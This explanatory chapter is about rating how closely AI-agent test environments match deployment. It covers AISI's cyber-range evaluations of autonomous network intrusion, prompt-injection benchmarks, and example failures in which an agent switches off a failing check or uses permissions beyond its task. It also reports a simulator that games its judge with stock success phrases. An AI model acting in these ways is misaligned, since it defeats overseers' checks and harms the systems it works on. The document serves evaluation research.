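The performance figures point to a possible flaw in the simulation that the grades don't show. In one layout, people took an average of 158 seconds on tasks of medium difficulty but only 76 seconds on difficult ones. Gajo and colleagues attribute the slower times on medium tasks mainly to participants' unfamiliarity with the barcode scanner, and note that some of the difficult tasks didn't involve the checkout. If the virtual scanner is harder to use than a real one, the times partly reflect a quirk of the simulation. Testing this would require timing people on the same tasks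 in a real convenience store.

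## Why sensory measures fail for tasks done through text and tools

A refund agent receives only text in both the test shop and the live one, so both shops get the same low score for vividness, Steuer's term for sensory richness. The same is true of a coding agent, which reads files, instructions and error messages as text both in tests and in deployment.

The difference in vividness between the test and live environments is therefore zero whether the test environment is a simplified shop with ten orders, an exact replica of the live shop, or a shop whose refund tool returns nonsense. Measuring vividness doesn't help evaluators choose between the three.

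Part of the measure can still apply to text, because Steuer ties depth to the amount of data a medium encodes. If a live order record has forty fields and the test copy has six, a rater who counts characters will notice the difference. Counting would catch crude simplifications like this one, but it wouldn't show whether the text is right.

### The telephone and the delivery date

Following the psychologist James Gibson, Steuer treats the perception of speech as symbolic. On this view, a telephone line can work well with little bandwidth because it conveys the content once the listener can make out the words. He also notes that people who phone an airline often ask where the operator "really is", because the line gives them no surroundings in which to picture the voice. The answer may make the caller more comfortable, but it doesn't change the reservation.

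The argument is stronger for text than for speech. Listeners have to recognise spoken words from sound, which varies in quality, whereas a language model receives text directly as symbols. Once every character is correct, a richer medium would add no content.

But a single wrong value can do more damage than a noisy line. Suppose the shop delivered an order on 3 March 2026 and the customer asks for a refund on 20 April. That is 48 days later, so the agent should refuse under the 30-day limit. If the test copy gives the delivery date as 2026-03-30 instead of 2026-03-03, only 21 days have passed and the agent should agree. The two dates contain the same ten characters in a different order, so any measure of the amount of data will treat them as equal, although they require opposite decisions.

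The comparison with the telephone has two limits. First, a telephone conveys the caller's tone, which typed chat loses. This doesn't matter if the live agent also receives typed messages, but it would matter if the shop later connected the agent to a phone line. Second, a language model may respond differently to the same record in a different layout, even where a person would see no difference. Engineers should therefore copy the live system's exact text, including its odd abbreviations, which is usually easy to do.

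### Range, mapping and speed for a software agent

Interactivity, or how much a user can change the environment in real time, is more useful because it doesn't depend on the senses. Steuer described multi-user dungeons, online games in which players type commands and read descriptions of what happens, as "quite interactive".

Two of his three interactivity variables have a direct equivalent for software agents. At any moment the environment is in some state s, which includes its records, files and accounts. The agent chooses an action a from the set A(s) of actions open to it. A rule T then determines the new state s′ and the reply o that the agent receives:

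T(s, a) → (s′, o)

Range corresponds to A, the set of available actions, and mapping corresponds to T, which describes their effects. A test environment matches the live one in both respects if, in every situation the deployment claim covers, it offers the same actions and they have the same effects with the same probabilities.

Comparing range means comparing the actions themselves, because a live shop and its test version can each offer three operations and still differ. For example, the live refund tool may accept any amount, while the test tool only refunds orders in full. An agent that would refund 80 euros instead of 8 can't make that mistake in the test.

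Rating mapping means checking whether each action has the same effects as in deployment. A live refund might change the order record, start a payment, email the customer and return the item to stock. If the test tool only changes the record, an agent that checks the stock afterwards will see a different result than in the live shop. Mapping also includes the tools' names, because the agent uses them to guess what each tool does. A test copy should keep the live names even if they are confusing.

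The rater needs to grade speed by how closely the test matches the live system's timing, including its delays and timeouts, because an instant reply is no longer the ideal.

Many simulations also change only when the agent acts. In a live shop, another customer can buy the last office chair while the agent is composing its reply, and the agent then promises an exchange that the shop can't make. Engineers can simulate long delays, such as a two-day bank transfer, in seconds by moving the clock forward, provided they also change the dates in every email and log the agent can read.

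### Seven conditions outside the scheme

Even with these changes, Steuer's variables omit much of what makes live work difficult. Suppose a company tests a coding agent in a copy of its software project. For each omitted condition, the table gives one failure that the test could miss.

| Condition | Failure that a test without it could miss |
|---|---|
| Lasting state | The agent switches off a failing check to finish its task. The test resets afterwards, but at the company the check stays off and lets faulty code through a week later. |
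| Messy data | The live project's instructions are out of date, and a command they recommend now deletes a database. |
| Tool errors | A download stops halfway, and the agent continues as if the software had installed. |
| Other people and agents | A colleague edits a file while the agent is working on it, and the agent overwrites her changes. |
| Permissions | The test account can only change one folder. The live account can also change the public website, and the agent does so to fix a bug faster. |
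| Real consequences | The agent tries out an email function. The test discards the messages, but the live system sends them to 40,000 customers. |
| Length of operation | The agent obeys an instruction for 20 steps but breaks it after 300, when the instruction has dropped out of the text it can still read. |

Some of these conditions could fit under the existing variables, since permissions limit range and tool errors disrupt mapping. But a test account with unlimited permissions and a tool that never fails would then get the highest grades, even if the live account has narrow permissions and the live tool fails once a day.

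Unlike the other conditions, the one about consequences can't be fully included in a contained test. The engineers shouldn't send 40,000 real emails to find out whether the agent would, but they can record what it tried to send and count the attempt as a failure.

The importance of task length is easy to underestimate, but a tester can't reliably predict an agent's result on a long task from its results on short ones. If an agent completes each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.98, this is about 90% for 5 steps and 52% for 32. In practice an agent can notice a mistake and try again, which raises the figure, or build on an early mistake without noticing, which lowers it. The tester has to run long tasks to find out which effect is stronger.

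*CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, tests models on complete cyberattack scenarios. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix errors caused by their own actions. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. The failures it describes also seem to suggest that good scores on single tasks can make a model look more capable of a whole attack than it is.

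### A network attack without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". This network and a real company's network would get the same very low score for vividness, because an agent attacking either one types commands and reads the results. Vividness therefore doesn't capture the important differences between them.

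*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent uses the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and can process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. When the agent's record of the attack gets too long, software condenses it.

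AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

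The rise from three completions to six could be chance, because each figure comes from only ten attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for three completions and 26% to 88% for six. Other evidence suggests a real improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes it as much stronger than the early version. The scores of three and six came from the same simulated network, so a fidelity rating for that network would not have changed with them.

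AISI concludes from a completed run that Mythos Preview can, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has network access. The simulation begins after the attacker has gained this access, so it provides no evidence about whether the model could break in from outside.

AISI also says that the simulation has no active defenders, that its network lacks defensive tools companies often have, and that the agent faces no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. For these reasons, AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. In July 2026, AISI still listed the same three gaps.

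The missing penalty affects how an agent behaves as well as how far it gets. Scanning every machine on the network at once would probably set off an alarm in a monitored company, but it has no consequences in "The Last Ones", so the agent has no reason to be careful. If the network had defenders, they might lock the agent out at the fourth step, or the agent might work more quietly and still succeed. A tester can't determine which would happen from a completed run in the undefended network.

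Another difference is that the test network is certain to contain a route to the database, because AISI's experts built a chain of vulnerabilities into it. A real network may have no such route. A completed run therefore shows that a model can find and follow a route when one exists, but not how many companies it could attack successfully.

A model that can't defeat an undefended network should have even less chance against a defended one, but a failed run doesn't always show that the model lacks the ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making more progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit might turn some failures into successes. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. "Cooling Tower" tests attacks on the technology that controls industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in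 the sections on ordinary computer systems. AISI therefore did not treat the failure as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial technology.

Adding defenders is the obvious remedy, and AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also think relevant tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn, however, that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and depend on how skilled the defenders are. A model that fails against an expert team might succeed against a tired one, so a rater would have to describe the defenders as well as the network.

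Testers can also start with a real system. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to search for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a working copy for trying out changes. They found a previously unknown mistake that let attackers impersonate other users. A copy like this contains the accidental details of a real configuration, which are hard to invent. But the staff were working with the models to repair the platform, so the exercise doesn't show how far an agent would get on its own against people trying to stop it.

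### Agents that depend on images

Sensory measures are much more useful for agents that work from images. A delivery robot has to recognise a kerb, a driving system has to find the edges of the road, and some office agents operate a computer through screenshots. If the refund agent worked from screenshots, its deployment conditions would again include the typeface of the chat window, along with the size of the buttons and any pop-up that covers part of the order.

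For these agents, depth is a deployment condition, as it was with the customers' blurred photographs. The rater can check it by comparing resolution, contrast and frame rate between the test and deployment. Many agents use both text and images, so it is best to assess what the agent receives at each step rather than classify the agent as a whole.

However, a close visual match is not enough. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) distinguishes between input fidelity and output fidelity. A synthetic image has input fidelity if it differs from a real one by less than a chosen amount, and output fidelity if the system's outputs for the two images differ by less than another chosen amount. Input fidelity does not guarantee output fidelity, because a small change in an image can cause a large change in a neural network's output. This distinction gives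 the common warning that "photo-realistic is not real" a precise meaning for driving simulators.

### The same output from different evidence

Matching outputs may not be enough either. A driving system could turn left in a real scene because it detects a pedestrian, and turn left in the synthetic copy because it misreads a road sign. The simulation would then provide little evidence about how the system responds to pedestrians. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such cases.

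The study used 2,126 pairs of images. One image in each pair came from KITTI, a collection of real driving footage, and the other from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same scenes from the same camera positions. The study ran both images through three trained systems, which predict the steering angle and mark the drivable area and lane lines.

For each image, an algorithm looked for the smallest change that would affect the system's output. The parts of the image that it had to change form a map of the evidence behind that output. The researchers averaged each map down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculated the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps:

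D = (1/256) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)²

Here Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the values in cell i for the real and synthetic images. If D is zero, the two maps are identical, and a larger D means the system relied on different parts of the two images.

If similar outputs always came from similar evidence, D would have a strong negative correlation with output agreement. On images set aside for testing, the rank correlation was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and +0.13 for lane lines. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two include zero. Appearance was also only weakly correlated with output agreement, by at most 0.21 in either direction.

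In one example, Safaei and colleagues also adjusted the synthetic image to make the drivable-area outputs match more closely. The output error fell by 74%, but the difference in evidence grew by 16%. This illustrates the problem well but proves little, because the figures come from a single pair of images.

The same group later tested whether the measure responds to a deliberate difference. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the steering system to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image and another to rely on the road. On 60 new images, both copies matched the original system's outputs equally well, so comparing outputs alone would not have revealed which one relied on the patch. But the difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large for that copy as for the other.

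They then tested ten image generators on 96 pairs of scenes. The correlations between output agreement and difference in evidence were again weak, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. For steering, closer outputs went with slightly less similar evidence. In 14.8% of the 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image seemed good by its appearance and outputs but ranked badly on evidence, close to the 13.5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. This suggests that an image's apparent quality was almost no help in predicting a change in evidence. The rankings only compare the images with each other, so the 14.8% is not a rate of dangerous errors.

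Appearance can be very misleading. The generator that most closely reproduced its target Virtual KITTI images had the lowest average overlap with the real photographs in drivable area, at 0.38. The highest overlap, 0.58, came from a generator that the researchers classified as a failure because its images were so poor.

The measure also has serious weaknesses. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method to find the decisive evidence, the two methods agreed closely for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The earlier paper reported that using the measure to tune an image generator made the evidence more alike, but the later one found no significant improvement. The two papers used different tuning methods and image selections, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

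Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend starting with ordinary checks of images and outputs, then using the evidence measure to choose scenes for people to review. A mismatch is a reason to doubt a simulated result, but a match does not prove that the system is safe.

Engineers can ask the same question about a text agent without images. If the refund agent correctly refuses a late request in the test shop, they can change the delivery date so that the order qualifies and run the conversation again. If the agent still refuses, it was relying at least partly on something other than the date, perhaps a note the engineers had added only to ineligible orders.

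## Grading environments for agents that use text and tools

Changing one delivery date and repeating the conversation tests only one feature of the test shop, but a rater has to grade every deployment condition on the list. In 2026, researchers published several schemes that can help with this when an agent works through text and tools. One places a whole environment in a category, another scores a single condition inside it, and another scores a single tool reply, so a top grade means something different in each.

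### The ladder of environment types

The simplest scheme sorts environments by type. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) applied it to 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, and to five related works such as training datasets. They coded each work on six aspects of its method, including how realistic the environment is, which has five ordered categories.

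| Rung | What the agent deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Records of past runs, which a model reads without acting | R-Judge has models look for safety risks in 569 records |
| Emulated tools | Replies that a language model writes in place of the tool | In ToolEmu, GPT-4 stands in for 311 tools |
| Isolated interactive tools | Tools that respond to the agent inside a closed setting | AgentHarm offers 104 synthetic tools and makes harmful requests |
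| Real tools in containers | Genuine software in a sealed-off part of a computer | OpenAgentSafety sets 356 tasks with a command line, a browser and a messaging program |
| Live systems | Real websites and services | WASP hides malicious instructions in web pages |

The top grade means that the agent acted on a real system, which may differ from the one in the deployment claim. For example, a test on a different live web shop would get the top grade but might provide little evidence about how the agent would handle refunds in the shop the claim covers.

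The imaginary test shop belongs on the middle rung because ordinary program code answers the refund agent's calls. To earn a higher grade, the engineers could install the real payment software in a container on the same fast machine as the agent. But that software would answer in milliseconds and never lose a reply, so the test still couldn't show whether the agent refunds an order twice after a lost reply. If a language model emulated the payment service, the shop would drop to a lower rung, but the engineers could instruct the model to leave some calls unanswered. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes models trained to imitate software environments in this way. One instruction specifies a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large download finishes and then fails during unpacking. A real computer with plenty of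 space would not produce that error.

AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" has a similar gap, because it has no defenders. Agents attack it with real security tools, which would otherwise put it at about the level of a container. Even a live test can miss a condition. For example, a refund agent that runs in the real shop for one quiet week in February handles none of the returns that follow Christmas.

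The ladder is also too coarse to separate most environments. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 are on the middle rung, four use containers, one is live and one relies on emulated tools. Two benchmarks picked at random share a rung 73% of the time. The middle rung includes both household simulators for robots and groups of negotiating agents, and a rater would need very different evidence to judge them.

Some of the codes are also debatable. Li, Fung and colleagues place AgentDojo, a test of resistance to malicious instructions, on the container rung, but their own comparison table describes its environment as a tool-use simulation. They acknowledge that a few benchmarks lie near a boundary, and they publish all their codes for others to check. They also want the makers of future benchmarks to report the type of environment. Raters would then know which faults to look for, though readers should treat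 the type only as a description. With emulated tools, for example, some apparent failures may not be real. When people reviewed the failures that ToolEmu had identified, they confirmed 68.8% as real-world risks. They rejected the other 31.2%, but that is not the rate at which ToolEmu reports safe runs as failures. The figure also doesn't separate errors caused by the emulated tools from errors made by the language model that judged the runs.

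### Two scores for each condition

*When Successful Strategies Fail* grades one condition at a time. The researchers take a command-line task an agent has solved, find something the solution relied on, and change it without telling the agent. In one task, the agent has to repair pip, which installs Python packages. The researchers add a setting that stops pip from searching the index of available packages, so even a repaired pip can't install anything until the agent finds the setting.

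Each change gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for how plausible the condition is and one for how faithfully the test reproduces it. For plausibility, 1 means "implausible or specific to the evaluator", 3 means "plausible in some deployments", and 5 means a documented or widely recognised kind of failure. For fidelity, 1 means "unfaithful or incoherent implementation" and 5 means "direct or near-exact reproduction of the real mechanism", with a simplification that preserves the central effect falling in between.

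The pip setting should score well on both, because a company that keeps its machines off the public internet might use it, and the test puts it in pip's real configuration file. Another task blocks nohup, a command that keeps a program running after its user logs out. The researchers put a script in front of the real command to reject the one launch the agent needs. Administrators restrict what users can run, but rarely in this way, so a strict rater might give the change a 3 for fidelity.

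Across the 345 altered tasks in the final test sets, the mean score was 3.77 for plausibility and 4.44 for fidelity. The rater, a language model, gave 196 changes a 5 for fidelity but only 27 a 5 for plausibility. It gave no 1s on either scale, which isn't surprising because the researchers' software had already discarded proposals that were too hard to implement and tasks that its own solver could not complete. These results therefore don't show whether the rater would recognise a really bad environment.

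The same scales apply to the conditions on the refund agent's list. A lost reply from the payment service gets a 5 for plausibility if the shop's own logs contain one. A tool that simulates this by immediately returning the word "timeout" might get a 2 for fidelity. To get a 5, the tool would have to keep the agent waiting, make the refund, and then fail to confirm it.

The rater also has to take an event's frequency from live logs and record it next to the two scores, because equally plausible events can differ in how often they happen. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in ordinary conversations but issues a second refund in 20% of those with a lost reply. If one conversation in 1,000 has a lost reply, the shop can expect one double refund in 5,000 conversations. If one in 50 does, it can expect one in 250. A manager who tolerates one error in 1,000 conversations could accept the lower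 rate but not the higher one, yet a lost reply would get a 5 for plausibility in both cases.

Two scores of five show that one altered condition is realistic, but the rest of the environment remains ungraded. If the rater scores every condition on the refund agent's list this way, the result is a fidelity profile, which contains a separate grade for each deployment condition.

### Comparing simulated replies with recorded ones

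When a language model writes a tool's replies, a rater can compare them with what the real tool returned. The Qwen Team built a benchmark of 2,170 such comparisons. The team recorded the actions of five advanced models, and the replies they received, as the models worked on tasks from nine established benchmarks in real environments, including command lines, search engines and phone apps. It then gave a simulator the record up to a certain point, along with the agent's next action, and had it predict the reply.

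Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares the predicted reply with the real one and scores it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Format is whether the prediction has the right structure, such as the same fields as a real order record. Factuality is whether its contents are correct. Consistency is whether it agrees with earlier replies, so that an order the agent has refunded stays refunded. Realism is whether the simulated system behaves like the real one in its style and values. Quality is whether the prediction is complete without being too long. The final score is the mean of the five, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

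The judge's instructions for command lines require an exact match only when the session fully determines the text, for instance because the agent wrote it to a file earlier. The contents of a file that existed before the session only have to be plausible, and timestamps and process numbers only need the right format and a sensible value. These rules exist because a simulator has no access to files that haven't appeared in the session, so it could match them exactly only by luck.

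That is reasonable for comparing simulators, but it could make a rating of the test shop badly wrong. Suppose the order records are in a file that the agent hasn't opened yet, and the simulator changes a delivery date from 3 March to 30 March, which reverses the refund decision. Under the command-line rules, the simulator loses no points because both dates are plausible. Engineers who borrow the rubric should give the simulator the complete order records at the start and require an exact match for every field the refund policy depends on. The Qwen Team found that its simulator became less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state.

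Averaging the scores can also hide a low factuality score. A reply that scores 1 for factuality and 5 for everything else still averages 4.2 out of 5, so a rater needs to see the factuality score separately.

The best of the 16 models compared, which the Qwen Team had trained as a simulator, scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. No model scored above 37.82 on search results, which change constantly and contain many facts that a simulator would have to get right. Factuality was the weakest dimension overall. The scores only measure how well individual replies match. The simulator works from the real record at every step, so its mistakes don't build up as they would over a whole conversation.

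The Qwen Team also wrote programs that check for particular faults, which may be more useful to a rater than the average score. In command-line cases where the correct reply was an error, GPT-5.4 returned an appropriate error 88.7% of the time. But in cases that depended on an earlier change, such as the agent's edit to a file, no model got more than 56.1% right. An emulated refund tool with this weakness might show a refund as unpaid after the agent has issued it. The test would then count a double refund against the agent, even though the live shop would have prevented it.

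The method also works for tools written in ordinary code. The engineers could take a few hundred calls from the live payment service's logs, send the same calls to the test tool from the same starting state, and compare the replies field by field. This doesn't require a language model as judge, but it can only check replies that the live system has already produced, so it provides the least evidence about rare failures.

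### Rule-based and learned environments

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), covers four criteria for judging environments: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. It treats symbolic environments, where rules written as code determine what happens, separately from neural environments, where a trained model does, as in the Qwen Team's simulators.

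The survey's formal definition helps explain why the two need different checks. The rule T used above for mapping gives the new state and the reply together, but the survey separates them into a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the new state and an observation function O(o | s, a) for what the agent observes. For a refund, P covers whether the money moves and O covers whether the agent gets a confirmation.

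In a symbolic shop, engineers can test the two functions separately. They can check the database to see whether a refund of 80 euros reduced the order's balance by 80 euros, and then check what the tool returned to the agent. In a neural shop, there may be no database. The simulator generates each reply from the conversation, so whether the refund "happened" depends on whether later replies reflect it. Engineers then have to run many conversations and look for contradictions.

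Symbolic and neural environments also tend to have different faults. A symbolic environment tends to leave things out, because nothing happens in it that the engineers didn't write. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, for example, a database query returned an empty list. A neural environment tends to output false information, so if the agent asks for an order that doesn't exist, the model may produce a convincing customer, address and delivery date. A rater should therefore test a symbolic environment with requests its engineers may not have expected, and a neural one with requests that should fail.

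Diversity and complexity need careful grading because developers also use environments to train agents. Fifty refund policies may be excellent for training, but if the live shop has only one, the other 49 don't bring the test closer to deployment. A test is diverse enough to support a claim about deployment when it includes the variety that the agent will encounter there.

Li, Jin and colleagues think the evaluation of correctness is well established but the other three criteria are under-researched. The criteria are a checklist without a scale, so a rater who wants a grade has to choose one. The survey also lists combinations of neural and symbolic environments as a direction for future work. This would suit the test shop well, because ordinary code could hold the orders and calculate the refunds while a language model wrote only the customers' messages.

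### Grading simulated customers

A rater can't grade a simulated customer's messages against a single correct reply, because a real customer could answer the same question in many ways. The rater can check some of what she says against the script, and the rest concerns how she behaves. For example, if she bought a pet bed in the script, she shouldn't ask to return a lamp.

Simulated customers tend to be too easy to deal with. Seshadri and colleagues found that language models playing customers are more polite than people. The model is also given the whole script, so it can state the order number and the exact request in its first message. A real customer, unlike the model, has money at stake. She may not know the order number, may describe the wrong item, and may give up halfway through.

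Both Seshadri and colleagues and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured such differences by having people play the customer in the same tasks as the models. But study participants are also playing a role, and they lose no money when the agent refuses a refund. Matching their behaviour is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the simulated customers behave like the shop's own.

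Simulated customers may be far too similar as a group even when every conversation is believable, and grading each conversation on believability could miss this serious fault. For a claim about forbidden refunds, a better approach is to compare how often customers react in each way, in simulation and in deployment, when the agent refuses. The figures below are invented.

| Reaction to a refusal | Live customers | Simulated customers |
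|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 40% | 75% |
| Objects once | 35% | 25% |
| Keeps pressing | 15% | 0% |
| Leaves without replying | 10% | 0% |

A standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (35 + 10 + 15 + 10) = 35%

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of live and simulated customers who react in way i. The result means that 35% of the simulated conversations would have to move to a different row to match the live ones. The distance ranges from 0% for identical shares to 100% for groups with no reactions in common. Small samples produce some distance by chance even if the two groups behave alike, so the rater should first compare two random halves of the live conversations to measure this effect.

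The distance doesn't reflect how much each difference matters to the claim. Here the test leaves out the 15% of customers who keep pressing, and they matter most because they are the most likely to talk the agent into a forbidden refund. The live figures may also be misleading if they come from conversations with human staff, since customers may push harder or give up sooner with a machine.

A grade for simulated customers applies only to the language model and instructions that produced them. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, changing only the model that simulated the customers raised the agent's success rate, so an engineer who upgrades that model needs to grade the customers again.

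### How reliable the raters are

The simplest way to check a scale is to have two people grade the same environments independently. But if most grades are high, the two will often agree by chance. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, 87% of the changes got a 4 or 5 for fidelity. A second rater who gave high grades to a random 87% would agree with the first about which changes deserve one in 0.87² + 0.13² of cases, or 77%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

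κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 90% of the changes, kappa would be only about 0.56.

There is little evidence that raters agree about how realistic an environment is. Li, Fung and colleagues cite 94% agreement between annotators for OpenAgentSafety. For another benchmark, ODCV-Bench, they report that a panel of four language models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Both results concern judgements of what agents did, and people who agree that an agent misbehaved may still disagree about whether its environment was realistic.

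Li, Fung and colleagues also had three language models review their table of the risks that each benchmark covers. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of its 450 entries. The researchers note that this figure probably overstates how reliable the entries are, because the models saw the existing answers first. The review also covered risks, not rungs on the ladder. A second rater who checks a fidelity grade should not see the first grade beforehand.

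Language models make cheap raters, but they have known biases. Li, Fung and colleagues report inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changes (about 40%), inflated scores for longer answers (about 15%) and a preference for a model's own output (5–7%). When the Qwen Team used a judge's scores to train its simulator, the simulator began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its replies more accurate. In a test shop, a phrase like that could mislead the refund agent into telling a customer that her refund had gone through.

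The choice of judge affects the scores more than the rankings. The Qwen Team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score the same simulators. Their rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but Gemini 3 Flash consistently gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest. These differences matter little for finding the best simulator, but they are a problem for a rule such as "use only simulators that score at least 60", because a simulator might pass with one judge and fail with another. Evaluators should report the judge, its version and its instructions with every rating.

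Realism ratings are most doubtful when designers grade their own work. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, GPT-5.5 proposed the changes, implemented them and scored how realistic they were, and the researchers kept one verdict per change. As precautions, they hid the solutions and tests from the judge and required it to give evidence before each score. But if GPT-5.5 has a mistaken idea of how a payment system fails, it may build that mistake into a change and then rate it realistic.

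Designers can also unintentionally misreport results in their own favour. The text of *Qwen-AgentWorld* ranks the team's larger simulator second on the code-based checks, with an average of 67.12. The paper's table puts it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 (72.93), Claude Opus 4.6 (70.72) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67.57). Readers can find this error only because the team published the full table.

Someone who runs the live system but did not build the test is usually a better rater than the test's designer. A clerk who handles refunds every day, for example, will notice that no simulated customer ever sends the wrong order number. Engineers can test the raters too, by adding ten known faults to copies of the test shop, mixing these with faithful copies, and counting how many faults each rater finds. The Qwen Team chose its judge in a similar way, by how well it distinguished real replies from simulated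 ones. Ten faults make only a rough test, because a rater who misses about a quarter of all faults still has a 5% chance of finding all ten.

### Choosing a scheme

Most test environments have several parts, and each part may need a different grading scheme. The refund agent's shop, for example, combines tools written in code with simulated customers.

| Part of the environment | Suitable scheme | Best rater | What a top grade leaves open |
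|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | The ladder, which shows that the agent takes no actions | Anyone with the test's documentation | Whether an agent that recognises a risk would avoid it |
| Tools written in code | Field-by-field comparison with live replies, then the scores for plausibility and fidelity | An engineer who did not build the tools | Failures that the live logs don't contain |
| Tools emulated by a language model | The five-dimension rubric, with exact matches for fields that affect the decision | A program for facts and lasting changes, and at least two judge models for the rest | Mistakes that build up over a long conversation |
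| Real tools in containers | Scores for plausibility and fidelity, especially for data, delays and other people | Staff who run the live system | How often each condition occurs |
| Live systems | A list of the deployment conditions that occurred during the test | Staff who run the live system | Conditions that did not occur, such as a seasonal rush |
| Simulated customers | Comparison of how often each behaviour occurs in live conversations | Staff who deal with customers | Lies that nobody has detected in the live conversations |
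| Large sets of generated environments | The survey's four criteria, with separate checks for rule-based and learned environments | A reviewer who inspects a random sample | Whether any one environment in the set matches a particular deployment |

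## Checking a rating against real outcomes

A fidelity grade describes a test environment, but people use it to predict how agents will perform in deployment. If a rater gives the test shop high grades for its refund tool and simulated customers, the shop's manager will expect an agent that does well there to do well with real customers too. Checking that expectation requires transfer evidence, which comes from running the same agents in the test shop and the real one and comparing their scores.

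The two sets of runs should differ only in the environment. The engineers keep the agent version, instructions, kinds of request and scoring the same. If live customers make harder requests than the simulated customers do, part of any difference in scores comes from the requests, and nobody can tell how much.

Paired runs with one agent show how far its score in the test shop was from its real result. With several agents, the engineers can also see whether the test scores rank them in the same order as their real results. Checking a grading scheme requires several test environments with different grades. The scheme works if scores from the environments with higher grades predict real results better.

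### Four measures and five agents

Let sᵢ be the score of agent i in simulation, rᵢ its score in the real setting, and n the number of agents. The simplest measure is the average gap:

Gap = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ|

The correlation (Pearson's, to be exact) measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. With s̄ and r̄ for the two means, the formula is:

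Correlation = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²]

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the agents. If no scores are tied and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks, it is:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added the mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, the evaluator finds every pair it forms with another agent that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, and takes the largest difference in real scores among these pairs, or zero if there are none. The measure is the average of these values over all agents, and lower is better.

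Suppose five refund agents have the following success rates, in percent.

| Agent | Test shop | Live shop | Gap | Largest real difference in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 | 35 | 5 (with B) |
| B | 70 | 50 | 20 | 5 (with A) |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 | 5 (with D) |
| D | 50 | 35 | 15 | 5 (with C) |
| E | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 36 | 24 | 4 |

The average gap is 24 points. The correlation is 650 / √(1000 × 570), or about 0.86. Four agents are each one rank out of place, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The rank violation is 4 points.

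This test shop is useful for choosing an agent. A, which scored highest in the test, does only 5 points worse in live use than B, the best agent there. But the test shop is badly misleading about how well any agent will do. A handled 80% of requests in the test but handles only 45% in live use.

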